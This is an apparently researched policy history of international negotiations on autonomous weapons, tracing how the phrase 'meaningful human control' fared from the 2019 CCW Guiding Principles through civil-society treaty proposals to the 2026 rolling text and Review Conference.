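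Principle (d) does contain the words "human" and "control", in the phrase "responsible chain of human command and control". This is presumably why Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that human control disappeared from the 2019 report as a "stand-alone phrase". "Command and control" is the military's term for how orders and authority pass from commanders to the units below them. A weapon can be within such a chain even if the named officer above it does not know what it will hit next.

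Moyes welcomed one implication of (d), that any gap in accountability would be the fault of the people who organised the chain and not of the technology. He worried more about commanders being formally accountable for results they could not reasonably have foreseen. Suppose headquarters authorises a weapon to search a whole province, and the duty officer who launches it is punished when it hits a bus. The chain of command has worked as (d) requires, but the officer has been held to account for a strike that nobody really decided on. Moyes feared that armies would get used to this and slowly stop expecting the accountable person to be the one who made the decision.

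### Recognition of the human role or a substitute for a standard

The principles were arguably the first international agreement that the human role matters. In 2016 states had agreed only that *views* on human involvement were important. In 2018 they agreed that human responsibility "must be retained", and in 2019 they added that interaction between people and weapons should ensure lawful use. The United States, Russia, Israel and India could each have blocked these sentences but did not. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin saw a consensus between 2017 and 2019 that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, and thought the eleventh principle reflected growing attention to human control.

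In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on the Way Forward* (2018), the campaigner Wareham thanked Gill for a "substantive outcome". By August 2019, in *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots*, she thought the CCW was "aiming too low and going too slow".

Acheson held the opposite view, that the group had left out the most important concept in the discussion to suit a few military powers. The wording is good evidence for this, because "human control" can be a standard that a given army meets or fails to meet, while "human-machine interaction" only names a topic, and was listed as one on the group's agenda. Much was still undecided when Gjorgjinski published his own summary on 8 November, in which he asked whether states should require direct human control with specific exceptions, or "meaningful (or another adjective) human control" with specific prohibitions.

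Principle (c) demands little, as its critics say, but it did not replace an agreed standard, because there had never been one. Even the ten principles of 2018 mentioned human control only as part of "command and control". In 2018 states let their consensus report describe proposals for human control, but in 2019 they could not agree to print the phrase on its own. Gjorgjinski used it in his summary, which he wrote from his own point of view. He recorded that many delegations considered meaningful human control necessary for compliance with the law, while others doubted that the term was useful when people interpreted it so differently.

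The principles also became more prominent than their drafters had planned. In September 2019 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and other countries endorsed them in a declaration of the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states that supports international cooperation. The ministers called for future weapons with autonomous functions to be firmly grounded in international law and "state-control", a term that does not specify which humans decide. Moyes pointed out that France and Germany could now say they had delivered the political declaration they had promised, although its content was just the eleven principles.

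### The national commentaries of 2020 and the Sixth Review Conference

The next chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, asked governments to explain how they would put the principles into practice at home. The pandemic forced the group to cancel its June session, which made the written answers, due by 1 August, more important. SIPRI counted 23 commentaries and working papers, from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement of mostly developing countries, and civil society organisations. The group then met from 21 to 25 September 2020. According to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), delegates from 56 of the CCW's 125 parties took part, many in person and others online.

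Kārkliņš wrote a paper on what the commentaries had in common. In its response, Human Rights Watch (2020) noted "widespread use of the term 'human control'", though some states preferred other words. The text governments had been asked about did not contain the phrase, but many used it when they explained what they would do. Article 36 (2020) found the exercise useful because states had begun to set out more detailed positions. This gives some support to Moyes's idea of a placeholder, since the vague principle gave governments something specific to fill in.

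Although states agreed on the term, they still had not agreed on what it meant. In its September statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) cited Kārkliņš's finding that states had more work to do on the type and extent of human involvement or control. Article 36 had asked governments to do much the same work in 2013.

In a statement on policy options, *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), the United States said that principle (h) "recognizes" that the technology can be used to uphold compliance with humanitarian law. Principle (h) says only that states should consider such uses. The six Latin American governments had kept the word "benefits" out of the text in 2018, but the Americans could still cite it as agreement that benefits existed. The US delegation also argued that the group should settle the substance before discussing whether the result would be a treaty.

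Human Rights Watch described the Sixth Review Conference of December 2021 as the deadline for states to either agree to negotiate a binding instrument or choose another forum. During 2021 the expert group's chair sought agreement on fuller wording than the principles contained, but delegations did not reach consensus. The Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

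## Treaty proposals from civil society

In November 2019, the month CCW states adopted the Guiding Principles, Stop Killer Robots published an outline of the treaty it wanted instead, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic prepared it with her students. *Key Elements* leaves the exact wording to negotiators but sets out what "meaningful human control" might require governments to do.

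### The Key Elements

The treaty would apply to all weapons that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor inputs, which includes guns like the Phalanx. The campaign proposed three kinds of obligation:

1. A general obligation on states to keep all use of force under meaningful human control.
2. Prohibitions on developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control. The campaign suggested that these could extend to weapons that select people as targets, however well someone controls them.
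3. Positive obligations to ensure that people use all other sensor-based weapons only under meaningful human control.

The general obligation concerns conduct rather than a type of machine, so negotiators would not have to predict future technology, and the rule would bind police forces as well as armies. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, an October 2020 report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, adds that the obligation would cover algorithms throughout the targeting process. It would therefore apply to an officer who approves a computer's list of targets within seconds, a case the ICRC's 2021 recommendations leave out.

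But this wording also omits Article 36's call for control over individual attacks, since "the use of force" can mean one missile or a whole air campaign. The treaty's more detailed duties would have to require someone to judge each attack.

Those duties would come from ten components of control, which the campaign took from international discussions and expert publications. The campaign gave only a few examples: operators should understand a weapon before activating it, weapons should meet minimum standards of predictability and reliability, and states could limit the time or area of use. The table applies the same approach to the other components.

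| Group | Component | Duty it would create |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Understanding of the surroundings | Find out who and what is in the area |
| | Understanding of the weapon | Know how it works and what it might identify as a target |
| | Time to deliberate | Give the operator long enough to judge the attack |
| Technological | Predictability and reliability | Meet minimum standards before use |
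| | Relevant information | Build the weapon to pass this on to its operator |
| | Intervention | Enable a person to step in after activation |
| Operational | Time between legal assessment and force | Strike while the assessment is still valid |
| | Duration | Limit how long the weapon operates |
| | Area | Limit the size and kind of area |
| | Type of target | Limit what the weapon may attack |

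The campaign wrote that none of these components is enough alone and that they often work together. It did not say which ones a treaty should require, so two treaties could both follow the Key Elements and differ greatly in strictness.

### From a ban to a mixture of rules

For years the campaign had mainly asked for a ban. In April 2018 it said it was working to retain control "by banning the development, production, and use" of fully autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, 2018). In March 2019 it still called for a "ban treaty" but wanted it to include a principle of human control (Human Rights Watch, *Statement on Options for Future Work*, 2019). Article 36 had combined a ban with a positive obligation since 2014, so the change was smaller for Article 36 than for its allies.

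One reason for the change was that a ban on certain weapons doesn't prevent people from using permitted ones badly. Richard Moyes made this argument in *Target profiles*, an August 2019 Article 36 paper that Docherty cites. He thought sufficient control would always depend partly on how people behave, and that states could not reduce the problem to one set of weapons.

A ban also requires a definition of "fully autonomous". France and Germany told the CCW in 2018 that such weapons did not yet exist. On that view, a ban would have covered no existing weapon. If a treaty instead covers a broad category of weapons and sets different rules within it, states can decide what a Phalanx crew must do without first deciding whether the gun is automatic or autonomous.

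There was probably a political reason too. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report by Amoroso and Tamburrini for ICRAC, observes that many states took an interest in meaningful human control but not in a pre-emptive ban. A government that wants to keep its missile defences can support a mixed treaty more easily than a ban.

Some supporters of a ban feared that regulating other weapons would weaken it. In the FAQ *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2020) replied that the positive obligations create no exceptions to the prohibitions, because they cover weapons that are acceptable by design but that people could still use without control. This is sound as far as the text goes, but in practice a manufacturer would have good reason to argue that its weapon is dangerous only when misused and so belongs in the regulated group.

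### Article 36's rules for sensor-based weapons

Moyes based his model on the difference between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". A traditional artillery shell lands at a place and time someone has chosen, whereas a sensor-based weapon strikes whenever and wherever its sensors detect something matching its target profile.

Moyes's simplest example is the landmine, which he illustrates with an anti-personnel mine that explodes under more than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under more than 150 kg. The designers of the anti-vehicle mine want to hit vehicles, but its profile is only a weight. Moyes cites research from Loughborough University, which found that a skipping child can quite easily exert more than 150 kg of downward force. He wanted rules to deal with this difference between what designers intend to hit and what the profile includes.

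In its November 2019 policy note *Target profiles*, Article 36 (2019) proposed that states ban all weapons that use sensors to identify people as targets. States would also ban weapons too complex for anyone to control meaningfully, such as those with a machine-learned target profile whose triggers the commander doesn't know, or a profile that changes during use without a commander's approval. For the remaining weapons, users would have to understand the profile, including its unintended matches, and limit the area and duration of use. Article 36 also suggested a duty to control the number of strikes within an attack.

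Another of Moyes's draft rules would stop commanders from counting on a weapon to recognise and spare civilians. Moyes accepted that it sounds beneficial for a munition's software to hold fire when it detects an ambulance, but the law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. If armies relied on such software, civilians would have to make themselves recognisable to it, and commanders might feel free to use the weapon in places they knew little about.

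Two years later, a campaign leaflet used much the same structure and summed up one rule as "not killing people with sensors" (Stop Killer Robots, 2021). The 2019 Key Elements had said only that the prohibitions "could" extend to weapons that use sensors to kill people.

The two proposals differ most in how they use the phrase. The first prohibition in the Key Elements contains the words "without meaningful human control", so states or courts would have to decide what those words mean. Article 36, which coined the phrase, said that the structure of its proposal did not require anyone to settle the question "what is human control?" first.

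### Precedents in existing treaties

The 2020 report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued that negotiators could build each element of the treaty from existing law. For the general obligation, it cited Article 48 of the First Additional Protocol, which states the principle of distinction. Later articles turn it into specific rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duty to take precautions. The general obligation would likewise guide how states interpret the treaty's other provisions and would close gaps between them.

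Campaigners cited the treaties on chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as precedents for the prohibitions, since all four ban development and production as well as use. The chemical weapons treaty prohibits toxic chemicals as weapons but leaves states free to research and trade chemicals for permitted purposes. This answers the worry that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hold back peaceful uses of the same technology, such as civilian robotics.

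The precedents for a ban on targeting people are weaker. Human Rights Watch cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other texts that affirm human dignity, but none of these makes a weapon unlawful because it identifies people by heat or weight. The cluster munitions treaty mentions dignity, but in connection with victims' rights. The two groups acknowledged that no single source provides a complete model.

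Moyes found that the CCW's own landmine protocol offers a close precedent for the positive obligations. It requires certain mines to be fenced and monitored to keep civilians away. These rules leave the mines' crude sensors unchanged, so people have to control the surroundings. Moyes also pointed out that this approach can fail because fences decay and soldiers may have to flee while the mines are still active.

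### A loitering munition under the Key Elements

Suppose an army has a munition that can circle for six hours, looking for engine heat that matches a stored vehicle profile. It carries one warhead and dives on the first match it finds. A scout has reported four armoured vehicles near a market town, and a commander wants to destroy one of them. Moyes also uses this kind of profile as an example. The munition clearly falls within the treaty's scope because its sensor will determine which vehicle it hits.

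The treaty probably doesn't prohibit the munition if engineers specified the heat pattern and can explain what matches it. If the profile comes from machine learning and nobody can predict what will trigger an attack, the munition is probably banned. The ban would apply even more clearly to a version that could alter critical targeting parameters in flight without human authorisation.

The prohibition on targeting people would not apply because the profile describes vehicles, even though the crew may die. Moyes accepted this and distinguished between a weapon that identifies people as targets and one that harms people as a result of its attack. The distinction is a clear rule for engineers, but it is harder to defend morally, because a soldier killed when a sensor detects a warm engine is not obviously shown more respect than one killed when it detects body heat.

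The commander has to know that lorries, buses and tractors may also match the target profile. Testers can't establish this if they have tried the munition only on armoured vehicles. The commander must also know what else is in the search area. Suppose it contains four armoured vehicles and twelve civilian ones, and the munition is equally likely to find any of them first. The chance that it hits an armoured vehicle is 25%. If the commander narrows the search to a track with the four armoured vehicles and one tractor, the chance rises to 80%. The commander would still have to judge whether a one-in-five risk of hitting the tractor is acceptable.

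The number of strikes matters for the same reason. A larger munition that could hit four different vehicles in the original area would, on average, hit three civilian ones. Article 36 suggests a duty to control the number of strikes, which addresses this risk directly, while the Key Elements address it only through the other limits.

The commander must also limit how long the munition operates. It has fuel for six hours, but the scout's report may be out of date after fifteen minutes if people are driving to market. The Key Elements would require the commander to choose limits on duration and area within which the original assessment remains valid, but they don't set a maximum for either.

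Finally, someone should be able to stop the attack if a bus turns onto the track. This requires a radio link, a display that shows what the munition has found, and an operator with enough time to react. It is unclear whether a munition without such a link would be unlawful. It would be if negotiators made the ability to intervene compulsory, but if they treated it as one component among several, a very small area and a short search might make up for its absence, as with Article 36's sensor-fused shell.

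The general obligation would apply in addition to the detailed duties. A commander might satisfy each duty for a single munition and then launch forty from a software-generated list without anyone considering their combined effect. The detailed duties might not cover this, but the army would still have to show that a person controlled the use of force.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would be stricter. They rank human control on five levels, from a person who selects the target and starts the attack to a program that does everything after activation. By default, they would require one of the top two, at which a person chooses the target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions. They treat loitering as a reason to insist on those levels, and they consider the lowest level incompatible with meaningful human control. Under their rules, the munition could look for vehicles, but a person would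 have to choose which one to hit. Even within the campaign, then, people applying the same phrase could reach different verdicts on the same weapon.

### The wording in state proposals

Several governments soon proposed similar structures. In its 2021 comparison of state positions, Human Rights Watch found that at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke at the September 2020 session used the term "human control". At least 16 referred to "meaningful human control" as a term that they or others embraced, so not all of them necessarily endorsed it. Mexico and Sweden spoke of control over the use of force, as in the Key Elements, but most states that addressed the point wanted control over weapons systems.

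More detailed proposals followed in 2021. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), an informal Group of 10 (seven Latin American states, including Argentina, together with Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone) wanted a new CCW protocol to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and autonomous weapons without sufficient "predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability". Argentina and other states later tabled a draft Protocol VI. Brazil, Chile and Mexico proposed banning weapons that lacked human control, made life-and-death decisions, made it impossible to assign responsibility, or were too complex for a person to understand or explain.

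These lists resemble the Key Elements, but that doesn't prove diplomats copied the Key Elements. Human Rights Watch was comparing the states' positions with a proposal its staff had helped to write. Austria, Brazil and Chile had asked for negotiations on meaningful human control in 2018, before the Key Elements existed, and by late 2021 governments could also draw on the ICRC's recommendations. The Group of 10's list shows how states could adopt the structure while replacing the campaigners' phrase with more technical terms.

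Diplomats came to call this structure a "two-tier" approach. The ICRC says it is widely supported and does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. One tier prohibits unacceptable weapons and the other regulates the rest, matching the second and third obligations in the Key Elements. The general obligation has no tier of its own, so a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover an officer who approves a computer's list unless states added a separate rule.

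### Objections and replies

Verification is the hardest problem for the drafters. An inspector can count missiles but can't see from the outside whether a munition will search for ten minutes or six hours, and an army could change the setting after the inspection. The Key Elements call for reporting and for either detailed verification measures or cooperative compliance mechanisms, but don't design any of them. Docherty argued that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor. This is true of a ban on targeting people but less true of a duty to understand the surroundings.

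Article 36's *Evaluating 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes* (2017) suggested that a treaty require weapons reviewers to check whether a weapon allows enough human control. Article 36 admitted that reviews alone would not be sufficient. Reviews are also national, so each government would judge its own weapons. The proposal shows how a willing state could comply, but not how other states could detect cheating.

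Docherty wrote that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control because they work within tight parameters in relatively controlled surroundings, fire at munitions rather than people, and allow a human override. She thought the final treaty would be unlikely to restrict them. A navy might want a firmer assurance, however, since she also left it to negotiators to decide how existing systems fit in.

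Amoroso and Tamburrini offered more certainty by proposing explicit exceptions. A weapon that defends a site or vehicle with people in it could select and engage targets by itself if a supervisor could override it. This exception would cover the usual use of the Phalanx but not the defence of empty drone boats, a use the Pentagon exempted from senior review in 2023.

The United States objected that no "one-size-fits-all" level of human judgment exists, which raises the question of whether control can be written down as a rule. Docherty replied that the law already uses comparably abstract standards, such as a commander's "effective command and control" over subordinates, and that courts and governments clarify such terms over time. This answers the charge that the phrase is too vague to be law, but it helps less with a weapon that an army wants to use before any court has ruled.

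Amoroso and Tamburrini partly agreed with the United States. They thought a single formula would be either too permissive or too strict, and proposed "if-then" rules instead, under which the level of control required by law would depend on a weapon's mission, location and way of working. These rules would be more precise, but states would have to negotiate the exceptions one by one and perhaps revisit them whenever the technology changed.

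Moyes preferred general duties because he thought numerical limits would be arbitrary, perhaps inevitably. Under his draft rules, a commander would have to limit area and duration enough to "fulfil their legal obligations". A state that considers existing law sufficient could reply that this adds nothing, but the rules would at least require the commander to set limits. Moyes asked such states to explain which weapons and practices their reading of the law allows.

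### The campaign's position in 2025–2026

Stop Killer Robots describes itself in *About Us* as a coalition of more than 300 organisations that wants a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. Its policy page now lists two prohibitions, one on weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control and one on all systems that use sensors to target humans. Its examples of the first kind are weapons whose location or duration of use nobody can limit, and weapons whose mission parameters could change during an operation without human approval. The page gives meaningful human control over the use of force as the treaty's overall aim and lists no separate general obligation. Article 36 (2024) takes a similar position and wants prohibitions and positive obligations to "work together" to ensure control.

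By 2026 the campaigners were willing to begin negotiations from a text that fell short of this. For the expert group's last session before the Review Conference, the ICRC (2026) recommended that the group's draft also ban weapons that target people directly. After the session, Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted text did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

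The Review Conference did not adopt a negotiating mandate. JURIST reported that the campaign called the result diluted and complained that it would delay a ban on anti-personnel systems. Midway through the conference, a campaign headline had announced that 98 states "support" a binding instrument, but JURIST describes the same count as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Docherty had written in 2020 that a strong treaty would probably require leaving the CCW for the UN General Assembly or an independent process like the one that banned landmines. The difference between supporting a treaty and being open to negotiating one would matter there, because either route could proceed without Russia's or America's consent but would need governments prepared to sign.

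## The expert group's rolling text and the 2026 Review Conference

From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's expert group worked on a draft of possible rules for autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 its members accepted a version by consensus. For much of that time the drafts contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American directive with the campaigners' "control". The wording changed again in the group's last week. In November the Seventh Review Conference had to decide whether states would negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two more years but did not settle whether the result would be binding.

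### A mandate for "elements"

At their annual meeting in 2023, the CCW's parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are parts such as a definition or a prohibition, and an instrument can be anything from a treaty protocol to a political declaration. The United States and Russia, which saw no need for new law, could therefore help write the text without agreeing to a treaty, while Austria and Brazil could work on it in the hope that it would become one. But the group could also finish its work without resolving the two sides' main disagreement, which was whether the rules should be binding.

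Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired all the sessions. In a briefing to UN delegates (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), he noted that the group had never had a three-year mandate before. The group met for ten days a year, in two sessions. During the second session of 2024, he combined states' proposals into a draft, which he called his "best guess" at the elements. He revised it after each round of talks, hence the name "rolling text". His own government had adopted meaningful human control as its national standard in 2016, but as chair he needed words that every delegation could accept.

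The method let delegations argue about particular sentences instead of repeating general positions. It also let them postpone objections. The preface to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 records a provisional consensus but adds that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could leave a sentence unchallenged for a year and still reject it in the final week.

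The drafts also did not always show disagreement. Diplomats usually put disputed words in square brackets, but in the December draft only the opening words of the definition are bracketed. The passage on human control has no brackets, although Israel later reminded the group that it and some other states had objected to the wording in earlier discussions.

### The main versions compared

| Version | The standard | Other changes that affect human control |
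|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | "Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | Weapons needing only nominal human input count as autonomous |
| 8 November 2024 | "Context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Prohibition on using weapons that operate without it |
| 12 May 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Use restricted to objects that are military by nature |
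| 18 December 2025 | Same as in May | Five measures listed; no separate prohibition on weapons that lack control |
| July 2026 | Human judgement and control | Predictability requirement restored; restriction to military objects removed |
| September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | Duty not to make or transfer unlawful weapons removed |

Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) preserves the July 2024 wording. The draft used "involvement", the noun states had chosen in 2016 to avoid saying "control". But it also treated a weapon as autonomous if it required "only nominal human input after activation", so an army could not have exempted a weapon from the rules by having someone press a button whenever a light came on. Article 36 welcomed this provision as protection against bad-faith interpretations, and treated the draft's "involvement" phrase as another name for meaningful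 human control.

By November "control" had replaced "involvement". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the version of 8 November 2024, which described human control and judgement as essential and prohibited the use of weapons that operated without them. In its *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 recognised the combination of a positive obligation and a prohibition, which it had proposed ten years earlier. The draft lacked the word "meaningful" and the reference to individual attacks but was otherwise close to what Article 36 had asked for.

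Some governments would have preferred the older term, "human involvement". A United Nations transcript records one delegate who favoured it, as Britain did, but could accept "human control and judgment". In the spring of 2025 the chair reversed the order to "judgement and control". He also wrote a background paper on the phrase and asked delegations, among other things, whether control had to be direct. Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed the paper and called the phrase a "related concept" to meaningful human control, a more cautious description than Article 36's.

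The governments split into groups on the question. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper on the "human element" by eleven European states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. Eleven other states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, submitted draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. The United States and others had accepted the term "human element" in place of "human control" during the last night of talks in August 2019.

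The definition also became narrower. An early version covered weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage a target", while the December 2025 version covers those that "identify, select, and engage" one. The "or" matters for a weapon that selects among targets a person has already identified, because it performs only one of the first two tasks. The December version also dropped the sentence about nominal human input, so a government could now argue that an officer who approves each strike within seconds has intervened, and that the rules on autonomous weapons do not apply.

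### The December 2025 measures

The December draft makes human judgement and control a means to an end, namely keeping the use and effects of these weapons within international law. States "should ensure" such judgement and control through five measures, among others:

1. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting it identify, select and engage targets.
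2. The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects. They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously".
3. The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
4. Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
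5. The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only "military objects".

Article 36, SIPRI and the ICRC had all proposed versions of these limits. The cap on engagements addresses Moyes's worry that a single launch could lead to many strikes. The "and/or" in the fourth measure allows for weapons that operators cannot recall once fired, such as the sensor-fused shell that Article 36 described.

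The draft does not specify numbers for these limits. A commander could allow a munition to search a whole district for six hours and make up to eight strikes on vehicles, and would have limited everything the second measure mentions. That would not settle whether the commander could adequately anticipate the effects, and the draft gives no test for this beyond existing law.

The passage also omits Article 36's unit, the individual attack, and instead ties control to the "use and effects" of a weapon. The nearest equivalent is a separate prohibition on using a weapon whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This prohibition would probably rule out the six-hour search if farmers were driving through the district. But the result depends on whether the eight strikes count as one attack or eight, a question states had been unable to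 settle since 2014.

In den Bosch presented his changes to observers at an online meeting on 28 January 2026, which Acheson (2026) describes in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The same day, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the text lacked an explicit prohibition on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. It also objected to the omission of a sentence from an earlier draft that asked for effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible".

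The second omission changes how a lawyer would assess a weapon. Under the November 2024 version, the lawyer could have ruled out a weapon by showing that nobody could exercise the required control over it. The December 2025 version would require the lawyer to show either that the weapon had no possible lawful use or that nobody could anticipate and limit its effects in a particular attack. A manufacturer could rebut the first claim by identifying a single lawful use, such as in an empty stretch of sea.

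Human Rights Watch was willing to call the missing quality either "meaningful human control", the campaign's phrase, or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It thought the description of that quality mattered more than the term.

The group discussed the text again from 2 to 6 March 2026, a session that Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, calls the final stretch. In July the chair moved the elements into a draft report. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the return of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, this time as requirements for how the weapon works. But the list of measures had shrunk to four and no longer included the restriction to military objects.

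The ICRC wanted the text to say that users may direct these weapons only at military objectives "by nature", a limit it had suggested in 2021. It said earlier versions, such as the December draft, had contained this limit. But the December draft says "military objects", without "by nature", so it could already be read more broadly. The ICRC still considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and urged states to start them in 2027.

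### Support for negotiating from the text

In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks how support grew after that. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, but it lists the statements it counted. By the end of 2025, 46 states supported negotiating on the basis of the text. Another 26 joined them in March 2026, many through a statement by the African Group, and four more did so in the final session, bringing the total to 76.

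Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 parties. That would have been enough to win a majority vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so the 70 could only show the other parties how isolated they were.

The figure also doesn't measure support for what the group finally adopted. Automated Decision Research points out that these states were endorsing versions of the text under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, the first day of the last session. The text changed considerably over the next four days.

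### "Control and human judgment"

In den Bosch began the last week with new suggestions for the paragraphs on the human role. One of them replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". The debate about this change is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software.

The new phrase applies "human" only to judgment, whereas the old one required a person to exercise both judgment and control. A software boundary that stops a drone from leaving its search area could now count as control by itself, as long as a person had exercised judgment at some point. Portugal objected that control has to be human. Greece and Panama preferred the original but could accept the change, and Greece explained that the rest of the paragraph still made clear that humans exercise the control.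 The paragraph allowed humans to exercise it "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh warned that this must not make the human role merely remote or procedural.

Britain and Israel supported the new order. Britain argued that armed forces use many mechanisms to control their weapons and that human intervention is only one of them. It considered it essential that a person make the judgments the law requires, with the other measures carrying them out. Israel thought readers of the old phrase might assume that someone must control the weapon continuously, when people can also exercise judgment in designing it, planning the mission and deciding to activate it. Israel had made much the same argument in 2015.

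Israel's concern was reasonable, but it could have been met without changing the order. The ICRC told the same meeting that it agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that the law requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A sentence saying this would have ruled out the reading Israel feared, kept "human" attached to both nouns, and restored the reference to the individual attack.

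Ireland suggested edits to strengthen the link between judgment and control. Singapore supported that aim but objected to a proposal requiring people to remain able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon was operating. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The objection is sound for a weapon that fast or one out of radio contact, but much weaker for a drone that loiters for hours with a working link. The December draft had allowed for this difference by using "and/or" to accept self-destruction as an alternative.

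Delegations also disagreed about whether states had to apply all the measures or could choose among them. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose according to the circumstances. The ICRC, citing Egypt's support, said that all of them applied to every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. It observed that the measures were already mild, since they set no maximum area or time, and that some required only that a user *can* do something. Bangladesh complained that words such as "can limit" and "inter alia" risked making the safeguards optional. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which had disappeared from the text since December.

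Canada's reading would make the list nearly useless as a check. An army could name an officer in the chain of command, skip the limits on time and area, and say the context did not require them.

### How the September report became weaker

A third dispute was about which law these weapons must comply with. The chair's text referred to applicable "international law, in particular IHL". The United States proposed using wording from the CCW's preamble about the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict. Britain and Canada supported this, while Israel wanted to mention only international humanitarian law. Panama and Bangladesh defended the chair's broader reference because human rights law and international criminal law may also apply.

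The choice affects human control because the draft requires control as a means of complying with the law, so a user who must comply with more law needs more control. Human rights law, for instance, permits lethal force only as a last resort, a harder standard for a weapon to meet than the rules on attacking soldiers in war.

On 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised report and explained his changes, according to that day's United Nations transcript. He had adopted the preamble's language in the general rule and brought the paragraph on human control into line with it. He had also deleted the paragraph under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Without it, the prohibitions still cover using such a weapon but no longer cover building or selling one. He said some delegations had rejected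 "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

Another passage changed from a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon to a duty to ensure that they *can* understand it. The chair kept the requirement of predictability and explainability but added an explanation of the terms, because some delegations said that humanitarian law did not use them. In another United Nations transcript, a speaker had welcomed the same terms as a foundation for meaningful human control.

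The first reactions were mostly favourable. Switzerland saw the text as a possible basis for agreement but called it the minimum, and Belgium said any further dilution would upset the compromise. South Korea was ready to accept the text as it stood. The United States thought the draft balanced the different aims well but wanted it to state existing law accurately and to mark clearly whatever was not law. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction and asked for fine-tuning but did not specify any changes.

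The chair moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening, so the public record doesn't show who proposed the last changes. Austria said the following week that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought many last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, names the United States and Russia and calls the result "heavily watered-down". The transcripts support this for the American wording on applicable law but give less evidence of what Russia wanted removed.

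The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it included a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and described how people exercise them and which measures help. He called the agreed elements a "monumental result" but acknowledged that every delegation had made difficult concessions.

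States had agreed on considerably less in 2019, when the United States and Russia refused to allow the words "human control" in the Guiding Principles. Both countries now accepted control as a requirement. Judging by its statement at the preparatory meeting, Russia thought it had conceded little. It welcomed the report and called human control an important means of complying with the law, but repeated that each state should decide on its forms and methods. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions.

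The report ended by recommending that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group would continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and argued that more deliberation would not resolve anything the last week had left open. China and Britain hoped for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

### The Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

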